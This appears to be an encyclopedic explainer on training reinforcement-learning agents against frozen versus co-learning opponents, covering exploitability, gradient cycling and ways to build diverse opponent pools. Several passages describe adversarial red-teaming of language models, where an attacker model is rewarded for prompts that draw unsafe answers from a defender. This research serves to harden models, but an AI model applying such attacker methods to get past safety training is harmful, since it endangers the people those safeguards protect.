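# Training against frozen opponents, and why opponents that keep learning are hard to train with

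## Background: agents that learn by playing against each other

Training against frozen opponents is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. It is used for tasks that involve an adversary, such as a rival player, a force meant to topple a robot, or a person looking for a prompt that makes a chatbot give a dangerous answer. The opponents that play this role in training can be frozen, meaning they were trained earlier and no longer change, or they can keep learning alongside the program. Opponents that keep learning are harder to train with because every improvement on one side changes the problem for the other. With frozen opponents, the program faces an ordinary learning problem, but what it learns may work only against those opponents.

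### Policies, episodes and rewards

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduces a simulated sumo match as a test bed for agents that learn by playing against each other. Two jointed bodies stand in a round ring, and each tries to knock the other down or push it out. At every time step, an agent receives observations (its joint angles, the opponent's position, the time remaining) and moves its joints. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that gives probabilities over actions instead of one fixed choice. A full bout is called an episode. The winner receives a reward of +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and the learner's aim is to find a policy with the highest possible expected total reward. Because an untrained agent almost never wins, Bansal and colleagues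 also gave small rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving, and phased them out after roughly the first tenth of training.

A policy-gradient method improves the network directly. The learner plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, which picks actions partly at random. For each action, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted at that point. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, and the learner plays a new batch. The estimates reflect only the opponents in the batch, so an action that would lose badly to a different opponent is not penalized for that.

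A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The sumo match is nearly zero-sum, except that both agents receive a penalty of 1,000 for a draw. In much adversarial training, the developer makes the game zero-sum by giving the adversary the learner's reward with the sign reversed.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out the main concepts by hand. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the other player receives the negative of that amount.

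| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Against that player, paper earns r − s per game on average, scissors earns p − r, and rock earns s − p. A best response is whatever earns the most. If the player always chooses rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 every game. Against a player who chooses scissors 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the best response is rock, which earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game on average.

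Against the uniform mixture, which plays each move with probability one third, all three differences are zero and an opponent can't gain anything. Under any other policy, some difference is nonzero, and because the three always add up to zero, at least one must be positive, which an opponent can exploit. When both players use the uniform mixture, neither can do better by changing policy alone, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) notes that in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium strategy is also the only one an opponent cannot exploit.

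Exploitability measures this shortfall. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, for one strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, as the payoff of a best-responding opponent minus the payoff that opponent would get at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium payoff is zero, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the scissors-heavy player 0.4 and the uniform mixture 0. Papers differ in how they calculate exploitability for a pair of players, which matters when comparing their results. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the two players' best-response payoffs, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages them. If both players always choose rock, their exploitability is 2 under the first definition and 1 under the second.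 Under both definitions, it is zero only at an equilibrium.

An agent that is hard to exploit does not necessarily score well. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs from tournaments held in the early 2000s and ran them against each other in 1,000-round matches. The program that always plays rock lost every round to its toughest opponent and lost about 610 points a match on average. Playing uniformly at random averaged zero, even against the program that always plays rock. The best entrant, Greenberg, averaged 288 points a match by predicting its opponents' moves, and no program took more than about 4 points a match from it.

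A learner can aim for a best response to a fixed opponent or for an equilibrium policy, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) treats these as separate goals. A best response is easier to learn when the opponent is simple, such as one that always plays rock, but the paper finds that it is harder to learn in the worst case. Which goal training serves depends on the opponents the learner meets.

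### Who the learner trains against

The simplest arrangement uses one frozen opponent, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) call a constant adversary in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. In the procedure they describe, developers train an agent on the ordinary task, then train an adversary against it until the adversary stops improving. They then freeze the adversary and resume training the agent against it. Timbers and colleagues point out that fixing the opponent's policy turns the game into a single-agent environment, so standard methods apply. These methods move the agent towards a best response to that opponent. If the frozen opponent always plays rock, the learner ends up always playing paper, with a perfect training score and an exploitability of 1.

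Instead of using a single adversary, the training procedure can draw an opponent from a pool of frozen ones at the start of each episode, either uniformly or with weights. The learner then moves towards a best response to the mixture of opponents. The benefit is limited in single-round rock-paper-scissors. Against a pool that holds "always rock" and "always paper" in equal shares, the best response is still always paper, which now earns an average of 0.5 per game. If the pool also contains "always scissors", again with equal weights, every policy earns zero on average, so the learner has no reason to prefer a uniform mixture of moves to always playing rock, even though the pool covers every move. Pools work better in longer games, where a learner that remembers earlier rounds can work out which opponent it has drawn and respond to that one.

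In co-adaptive training, the opponents keep learning, usually by taking turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains one language model to attack another, has an attacker-only mode in which the defender stays frozen throughout. It also has a co-training mode in which each model in turn trains for a fixed number of steps while the other is frozen. Unlike an opponent that stays frozen throughout, the opponent in co-training will change again before the learner has finished training. Developers can also shorten the turns until each side makes one update at a time, or update both sides on the same batch of play.

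In self-play, a policy trains against itself or its own earlier versions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of schemes, from always playing the latest version to drawing evenly from the whole history. Drawing from the history is much like training against a frozen pool, because each saved copy (a checkpoint) never changes. But the pool grows as the learner does, so the problem the learner faces keeps shifting. Some other pools also fall between frozen and learning opponents. For example, the general procedure that Schott and colleagues give for training against a population of adversaries also updates the adversaries it has just used, so they are learning too.

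### Games, robots and language models

The evidence on these arrangements comes from three quite different settings. One is team strategy games such as Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters fight across a map and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Five policies have to coordinate with each other against five more, so each opponent in training is a whole team. Zhang and colleagues list video games alongside Go, chess and poker as the best-known successes of self-play.

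In simulated control tasks, the adversary applies disturbing forces. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had a flat two-legged figure learn to walk while a second policy pushed and pulled at its feet. At each step the walker received a reward and the adversary received its negative. The forces stand in for errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction or robot mass. The adversary's strength needs a limit, since a strong enough push defeats any walker and leaves it nothing to learn. Pinto and colleagues capped the force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, changed the objective for a pendulum-balancing task. Their adversary maximises the ratio of the damage it causes to the squared force it uses, so pushing harder helps it only when the damage grows proportionally faster than the squared force.

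When the policy is a language model, its observation is the text so far and its action is the text it writes. An attacker writes a prompt meant to cause an unsafe answer, and a defender replies. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. The paper proves that if a plain refusal scores zero, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The defender can secure zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt drew an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, but at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching. The guarantee covers safety as the reward model scores it, and according to the paper, training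 is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, the defender in this game sees the prompt before it moves, so it doesn't need to be unpredictable. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore models the game as sequential and uses a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which the defender must have a best reply to every possible prompt. That includes prompts the current attacker never writes, and the defender gets no practice on those if the attacker is frozen.

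In each training round of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours, the current defender answers them all, and a classifier marks which attacks succeeded. The attacker makes one policy-gradient pass over the results, using an advantage that compares the 16 prompts for each behaviour with each other. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that behaviour. The attacker then repeats these steps with its updated policy. If enough attacks have succeeded, the defender trains next, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. It also trains to prefer answering harmless requests to refusing them, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything.

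### What "diversity" refers to

Researchers in all three settings recommend diversity, but they mean at least three different things by it. One is variety among the opponents the learner faces. Training against ten frozen adversaries that all push a walker's left foot backwards is almost the same as training against one. Schott and colleagues want varied opponents to keep the learner from specialising against a narrow threat.

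Variety in one learner's behaviour is a property of a single policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays each move with equal probability is as varied as the game allows, while one that always plays rock has no variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* is about the loss of this kind of variety, where an attacker may succeed often with what amounts to one trick in different wordings.

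Variety across a population of learners is how much separately trained policies differ from each other. It can be high even when behavioural variety is absent. For example, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively form a varied population, although each player is completely predictable. Three copies of a player who chooses uniformly at random have no population variety, although each copy is unpredictable. Several of the algorithms that Zhang and colleagues survey reward a new policy for differing from the existing ones, measured by how the policies act or by how they fare against various opponents. If those policies later serve as a learner's frozen opponents, population variety becomes opponent variety. Otherwise, a population can have one without the other. Ten learners trained from different random starting points may all play differently even if they all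 trained against the same single opponent.

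## Deciding whether to freeze the opponent

Before choosing opponents for training, a developer has to decide whether they should go on learning.

### What freezing buys

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the learner's action a and the opponent's action b. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of moving to state s′, and r(s, a, b) the learner's reward. A frozen opponent picks b with probabilities σ(b | s) that never change, so its choice is a fixed source of chance, like a dice roll in a board game. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, fold that choice into the rules of the game by averaging over b:

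P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

Suppose that in some position of the sumo match, a lunge topples the opponent with probability 0.8 if the opponent stands still and 0.1 if it sidesteps. If the frozen opponent stands still three-quarters of the time in that position and sidesteps otherwise, the lunge's overall probability of success is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. The learner can therefore treat the opponent as part of an environment in which lunging from this position works 62.5% of the time.

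With the opponent's strategy fixed at σ, the agent faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Value iteration solves it by keeping a table Q(s, a) of estimated future reward and repeatedly replacing each entry with r_σ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_σ(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor below 1. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, fifty sweeps leave at most about half a percent of the original error. Choosing the highest-valued action in every state of the final table gives a best response to σ, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain.

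Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves the same reduction in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and points out that it also restores the convergence guarantee of Q-learning, which estimates the table from experience when the transition probabilities are unknown. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), a single policy is then optimal from every state. The opponent's reward does not appear in the folded formulas, so these results hold whether or not the game is zero-sum.

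The reduction is exact only if the state includes everything the opponent's choice depends on. If the opponent remembers earlier moves, Garrido-Merchán adds its memory to the state. If the learner can't observe that memory, the problem becomes partially observable and can be much harder. An algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP with a known model in time polynomial in the model's size, but the finite-horizon problem with hidden state is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. Opponents with short memories are easier to handle. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that the learner still faces a finite MDP when the opponent's memory is bounded, and that some best response needs no more memory than the opponent has.

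The learner also doesn't see which opponent it has drawn from the pool. Bighashdel and colleagues handle this by assuming perfect recall, meaning the learner remembers everything it has observed and done. Its history then contains all the available evidence about the opponent's identity, and the pool acts like one opponent with fixed action probabilities for each history. A policy network that receives only the current observation doesn't meet this assumption.

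### The game f(x, y) = xy

Matching pennies is a small game that shows what can go wrong when both sides learn. Each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Let y be the matching player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let x be the same difference for the other player. The matching player's expected gain is f(x, y) = xy. It changes y to maximise this gain, while the other player changes x to minimise it. At equilibrium both flip fair coins, so x = y = 0.

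The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η simultaneously, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η², because the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this calculation to explain instability in image generators trained against a network that classifies images as real or generated. With η = 0.1, and ignoring the limits of −1 and 1 on x and y, the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With η = 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance still grows by about 5%.

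Now suppose the players take turns, so that y is updated using the new value of x. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that alternating steps preserve a quantity close to the squared distance from equilibrium. In this game, that quantity is x² + y² − ηxy. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, it stays at 1.9, so the distance stays between 1.35 and 1.41. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without converging to it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) likewise finds that alternating steps stay bounded if they are small enough, while simultaneous steps diverge at any constant size.

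If y is frozen at 1, the slope for x is always 1, so x falls by 0.1 at every step. The table compares the three arrangements from the same starting point.

| Arrangement (η = 0.1, start at x = y = 1) | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both step simultaneously | 2.33 | 3.83 |
| They alternate | between 1.35 and 1.41 | between 1.35 and 1.41 |
| y frozen at 1 | 9.06 | 19.03 |

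Freezing the opponent takes the pair furthest from equilibrium, but it is the only arrangement in which the learner's score improves at every step. In the real coin game, x can't go below −1. It reaches −1 after 20 steps, and the learner then always shows tails against an opponent that always shows heads. This is the best response to that opponent, but an opponent that switched to tails would win every game.

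### Other difficulties with opponents that learn

Even without circling, a learning opponent makes the learner's experience outdated. Suppose the sumo opponent learns to sidestep three-quarters of the time. The lunge's success rate falls from 62.5% to 27.5%, although the learner hasn't changed. Many algorithms save simulation time by storing past play in a replay buffer and training on it repeatedly. A buffer with equal shares of old and new lunges would put the success rate at 45%, which is wrong for both versions of the opponent. The learner's value estimates lag for the same reason. Policy-gradient methods that discard each batch after use avoid the stale buffer, but they often rely on a value network whose predicted outcomes can still be out of date.

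A common remedy is to show the value network every player's actions during training. Garrido-Merchán argues that this keeps the network from averaging over different opponent behaviours, but the correct values still change as the opponents learn, and the stored data still comes from outdated policies.

An opponent that keeps learning also makes progress harder to see. Garrido-Merchán ran two copies of multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards moves with higher accumulated payoffs, against each other in rock-paper-scissors. Over 2,000 steps, the average score stayed at zero while the first player's probability of rock drifted from 0.40 to 0.14. The pair's distance from equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, rose from 0.036 to 1.20. A developer watching only the score would have missed both changes. If the opponent is frozen, a lasting rise in the score means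 the learner has improved against it.

A learner can also forget how to beat opponents it no longer meets. A rock-paper-scissors player that has learned to play paper against rock starts losing when the opponent switches to scissors, so training lowers the probability of paper. If the opponent later returns to rock, the player has to learn paper again. A network that can tell its opponents apart may still forget, because its responses share parameters and an update for the current opponent can overwrite a response to an earlier one. Training against a fixed pool counters this because the learner keeps meeting every opponent in the pool, but it doesn't protect skills learned against other opponents.

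The two sides may also improve at different speeds. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the learner wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when one side always wins. In a zero-sum game the variance is the same for both players, so when one side always wins, neither player has anything to learn from. The language-model attacker described earlier, which compares 16 prompts for each harmful behaviour, would have this problem well before its success rate reached zero. If each prompt succeeded independently 1% of the time, about 85% of the groups would contain only failures and contribute nothing to the update.

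There is less direct evidence on imbalance. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired eight learning algorithms against each other in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with both teams learning for 10 million steps. Policy-based methods tended to do well early and then decline, while most methods that learn action values kept improving. Since one team's win is the other's loss, the decline may only mean that the slower starters caught up. A frozen opponent can also be too strong or too weak, but the developer can measure the win rate before training and choose another. The frozen opponent also won't improve during the run.

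A second learner also takes more memory than a frozen opponent, especially when the policies are language models. A frozen model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 16 gigabytes. Training the whole model with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, because the system also stores gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and two running averages. Training only a small set of added weights takes much less extra memory.

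Freezing doesn't always reduce total computation, however. Some methods repeatedly freeze all the players and train a new best response for each one. Bighashdel and colleagues note that every round requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem for each player, with all the other players simulated each time.

### What the theory establishes

The circling in the xy game is an instance of a general result. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a large family of learning rules in which players favour moves that have scored well so far, with a penalty that stops them from committing too sharply to one move. They show that in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every move some probability, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, even if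 the two players use different penalties. A learner on such a path keeps losing and regaining the same policies, so training for longer doesn't bring it nearer to equilibrium.

That theorem covers learning in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Bailey and Piliouras that simultaneous updates of finite size move away from such equilibria instead of circling at a constant distance, even if the steps shrink over time. They also cite work showing that the path is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds could therefore end with quite different policies.

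Average play has much better guarantees. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 steps. The players kept switching moves, in longer and longer runs, and at every step each player's current policy was fully predictable and had an exploitability of 1. But over all 20,000 steps, each player played heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of 50%. In two-player zero-sum games, the move frequencies in fictitious play always converge to the set of equilibria.

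For gradient play, the order of updates matters even after averaging. Gidel and colleagues show that in the unbounded xy game, the average of alternating steps approaches equilibrium, with error proportional to 1/t after t steps, while the average of simultaneous steps diverges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) extends the 1/t rate to games with bounded strategies, such as probabilities, provided that the equilibrium lies inside the bounds and the steps are small. The paper's numerical analysis suggests that simultaneous updates converge only at a rate of 1/√t. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for alternating updates.

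A developer benefits from these results only by using the average policy instead of the latest one. This can be done by saving checkpoints throughout training and picking one at random before each match. The guarantee then applies to a collection of frozen policies, even though both players were learning when they produced it.

Two-player zero-sum games with many states can also be solved exactly. Garrido-Merchán describes Lloyd Shapley's version of value iteration, which replaces the maximum over the learner's actions with the equilibrium value of a small matrix game in each state. It converges as reliably as the single-agent version. The method works because it computes both players' strategies together, whereas two independent learners each treat the other as part of the environment. But solving a matrix game in every state is impractical for a walking robot or a language model.

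Outside zero-sum games, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete in general, according to work cited in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. Garrido-Merchán reports a similar hardness result for games with many states, even when the players take turns and only a rough approximation is needed.

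Another theorem, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, shows that when each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's, no smooth learning rule without memory or randomness reaches equilibrium in every game. Adding both memory and randomness can help in some cases.

Adversarial training can easily stop being zero-sum, for example when the sumo match penalizes draws or when a language-model defender gets a separate reward for answering harmless requests. These theorems describe the worst case, so training may still go well in a particular game, but the developer can't count on that in advance. By contrast, finding a best response to a frozen opponent still means solving an ordinary MDP.

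Neural networks weaken the guarantees for both approaches. The convergence proof for value iteration assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a network, correcting one estimate changes others, so the largest error may not shrink. Freezing the opponent therefore leaves an ordinary deep reinforcement learning problem, and training can still fail to converge.

The results on learning opponents typically assume that each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, or at least has no misleading local peaks. A network's payoff is not that simple as a function of its parameters. Gidel and colleagues point out that, for such objectives, an equilibrium in which each side uses one fixed set of parameters may not exist. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average their behaviour. Garrido-Merchán describes an algorithm, neural fictitious self-play, that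 avoids this problem by training a second network to imitate the agent's past play. The theory explains why training might cycle, but we can't use it to predict how badly a given pair of networks will do so.

### The case against freezing

The main objection to freezing the opponent is that the learner is no longer pushed towards equilibrium. *V-Learning* (2021) notes that a player can always achieve a best response with a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. A learner facing a frozen opponent therefore has no lasting reason to randomise, even in a game where equilibrium play requires it.

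A better frozen opponent doesn't solve this. In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads 50.5% of the time (y = 0.01), the learner's best response is still to show tails every time. This earns the learner 0.01 points per game, but it could lose 1 point per game against anyone who notices. If the opponent plays the exact equilibrium (y = 0), the slope for x is zero, so the learner stays wherever it started.

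A frozen opponent can also be too easy to beat. Li and colleagues observe that many algorithms win nearly 100% of their StarCraft battles against the game's built-in bots, which follow fixed rules. They cite an experiment in which two leading algorithms did about as well when their units could see only an identity number and the time step as when they had full information. A policy that wins with so little information has probably memorised a sequence of moves that works on those bots. A strong trained policy would probably be harder to beat this way than a scripted bot.

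How much the loss of unpredictability matters depends on what the adversary can see. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which one action succeeds with a probability that the adversary can set anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, while another always succeeds with probability 0.7. If the adversary sees the action before setting the probability, the learner can count on only a 0.6 chance of success from the first action, so it should always choose the second and gains nothing by randomising. If the adversary has to set the probability before seeing the action, the best policy may need to randomise. In simulated control, the designer determines which case applies by choosing whether the adversary network receives the learner's action as an input. A language-model defender moves second, so when the attacker is frozen it mostly loses practice on other prompts rather than unpredictability.

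Pressure towards equilibrium is also not enough to reach one, so the objection overstates the benefit of co-adaptive training if it relies on that pressure alone. A learning opponent exploits a player who always shows tails, but in the xy game the same pressure makes play circle or spiral outwards. Developers can reduce the circling with damping methods, which change the updates to pull play inwards. Without them, the latest policy from a co-adaptive run may be as exploitable as one trained against a frozen opponent. However, the co-adaptive run also produces a history of policies, and in a two-player zero-sum game their average can come close to equilibrium.

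### Conditions that favour each choice

Freezing works best when the opponents the learner will meet after training don't react to it. Errors in a simulator's friction or mass are a good example, since the real floor doesn't change in response to a robot's gait. Freezing also makes sense if the developer has the resources to train only one large model, or needs scores that are comparable from week to week. The learner should be able to observe or remember enough to recognise which opponent it faces, and it should win some but not all of its early episodes. The case for freezing is stronger in general-sum games, because co-adaptive training has few guarantees in them.

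Learning opponents are more useful than frozen ones when the real adversaries will study the finished policy and adapt to it, as people do when they look for ways around a chatbot's safety training. They are also worth the added difficulty if good play requires unpredictability, or if the learner already beats every available frozen opponent almost every time. Theory supports using them most strongly in two-player zero-sum games, if the developer saves checkpoints and can deploy a mixture of them. The two sides should start at roughly equal strength, and the developer needs a measure of progress other than the score between them, such as how much a newly trained adversary can gain against the current policy.

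## Making the frozen opponents and checking that they differ

A pool of frozen opponents is useful only if different opponents call for different responses from the learner. Developers can get variety by repeating ordinary training with something changed, by altering the reward, or by giving one language model different instructions or sampling settings. They then need to check that the opponents call for different responses, because policies that look different can still call for the same one.

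### Repeating ordinary training

The easiest way to vary the opponents is to change the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the chance events during training. The developer runs the same algorithm on the same game several times, with a different seed each time, and freezes each final policy. The runs can happen in parallel, but each opponent requires a full training run, and many runs may produce the same strategy.

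The two-player game stag hunt shows how badly seeds can fail. If both players hunt the stag, each gets 4, and if both hunt hare, each gets 1. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets a negative payoff c and the other gets 3. Both players hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on how often policy-gradient training finds the stag equilibrium. With c = −100, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner's probability of hunting it is above 101/102, or about 99%. If both players start below that threshold, training pushes both towards hare. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens (101/102)² of the time, so at most 2% of seeds succeed. A developer would need at least about 150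 seeds for a 95% chance of finding the stag equilibrium at least once.

Training with different random seeds can produce more varied opponents in games with several solutions that are about equally easy to find. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, trained policies by self-play for Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In two simple kitchens, policies trained with different seeds often converged on the same strategy. In two more complicated kitchens, policies from different seeds scored very low when paired, presumably because they had settled on different routines.

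A developer can also change the learning algorithm or its settings. In one of the simple kitchens, Lauffer and colleagues found that policies trained with a small bonus for random action choices were completely incompatible with those trained with a larger one. Switching algorithms takes more work than switching seeds because each algorithm needs its own tuning, and a pool as large as the nine-model StarCraft pool in the next section could need nine rounds of tuning. A badly tuned algorithm mostly adds a weak opponent. Because the algorithms all maximise the same reward, they may also find the same easy solution.

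Checkpoints require the least training per opponent because one run yields many. The developer saves the policy at intervals, measures each copy's strength and keeps a range from beginner to expert, so the learner has some opponents it can beat early on. The main requirement is storage, at 160 gigabytes for ten copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. But copies from one run often share blind spots, and the early ones may differ from the late ones mainly in making more mistakes. The saving interval also affects how much the copies differ. In the xy game with alternating steps, copies saved once per circuit, every 63 steps, would be almost identical, while copies saved every 16 steps would include four quite different strategies.

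### Changing the reward

Reward randomisation trains each opponent on a different version of the game's payoffs, because strategies that are hard to find in the original game can be easy to find in some of the altered ones. For stag hunt, Tang and colleagues draw all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, train on the altered game and test the policies on the original. They prove that N such runs find the stag equilibrium with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N. Six runs are therefore enough for 95%, whereas training on the original game with c = −100 takes at least 150 seeds.

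In larger games, the reward is often a weighted sum of a few events, and the method draws new weights. Tang and colleagues use a grid game in which two players earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. They tried changing the weights to 5 for catching the monster together, 0 for eating an apple and 2 for meeting the monster alone. With these weights, the players often learned to wait for the monster together on one square, and occasionally learned the best strategy, which is to meet up and then go after it.

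Randomising the reward also worked better than varying the seed in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version without a penalty for losing mass, parallel runs on the original reward did not learn to cooperate and averaged 3.3 points. The best policy from the randomised rewards averaged 6.0, and further training on the original reward raised this to 8.9.

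This method also needs one full training run per opponent. The reward must split into sensible parts, and someone has to choose which ones to vary. Many runs produce the same behaviour, so Tang and colleagues recommend keeping at least one policy for each behaviour rather than the whole set. Some policies make little sense in the original game. When the two Agar.io players shared all their rewards, the smaller one rarely hunted and waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. Fine-tuning on the original reward can remove such behaviour, but it may also pull different policies back to the same strategy.

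A more direct approach is to reward an opponent for differing from earlier ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, do this for a learner that has to adapt to a new opponent after a few games. They record each opponent's games against the learner and turn each game τ into a list of numbers, g(τ), that describes its states and actions. The similarity of two games is k(τ, τ′) = exp(−‖g(τ) − g(τ′)‖² / 2), which is 1 for identical games and approaches 0 as they diverge. The distance between opponents i and j, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

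MMD²(i, j) = (average k within i) + (average k within j) − 2 × (average k between i and j)

If the average similarity is 0.8 within each opponent's games and 0.3 between the two opponents' games, the squared distance is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. The distance is zero if both opponents produce the same distribution of games. Each new opponent maximises its winnings plus a weighted bonus for its distance from the most similar earlier opponent. Using only that distance stops a new opponent from earning the bonus by copying one predecessor and staying far from the rest.

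Wu and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, a small game with jacks, queens and kings. Opponents trained without the bonus made similar choices with each card, while those trained with it covered a wide range. In a grid version of soccer, removing the diverse opponents clearly lowered the learner's score.

The opponents have to train one after another, because each is compared with the earlier ones, and measuring the distance takes extra games. Wu and colleagues also keep adding opponents to the pool while the learner trains. The distance counts differences that don't matter to the learner, such as idle movements. It also levels off quickly. If two games differ by 1 in each of 20 numbers, their similarity is e^−10, or about 0.00005, so making them differ more barely increases the distance.

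### Using one language model as several opponents

A developer can create an opponent by giving a language model a written strategy instead of training one. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for six-round rock-paper-scissors and limit Texas hold'em poker. Experienced players wrote initial strategies, a language model expanded the set and put it into a standard form, and people checked that each strategy was coherent and produced stable behaviour. One frozen model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then acted as every opponent, with a different strategy in its prompt for each. The rock-paper-scissors strategies include fixed sequences, rules that react to the last move and counter-patterns several moves long. The poker strategies vary in how often they take each action, when they turn aggressive and whether they set traps.

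No opponent needs training, so this method mostly takes people's time, plus the compute to run the model for every move. But the model may not follow its instructions reliably, and the pool is limited to variations on what its writers thought of. Fixed strategies also give the learner little practice against opponents that change. The learner here was a second model that wrote notes about the opponent for a frozen player to use in the next game. With these notes, the player won an average of 2.03 chips per poker game against an opponent that kept its strategy, 1.21 against one that changed every two games, and 1.25 against one with a memory of its own. Without notes, the player lost 1.36 chips per game.

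Changing the sampling temperature is an even easier way to add variety. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and the temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. Two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the temperature of its frozen opponent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agents are trained to act for a person without revealing facts the other side could exploit, such as the highest rent the person would pay. The opponent reads the agent's reply, guesses the private facts and answers. Each group of candidate replies faces the opponent at a temperature of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. A judge model scores task progress and leakage from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward is its progress score minus half its leakage score.

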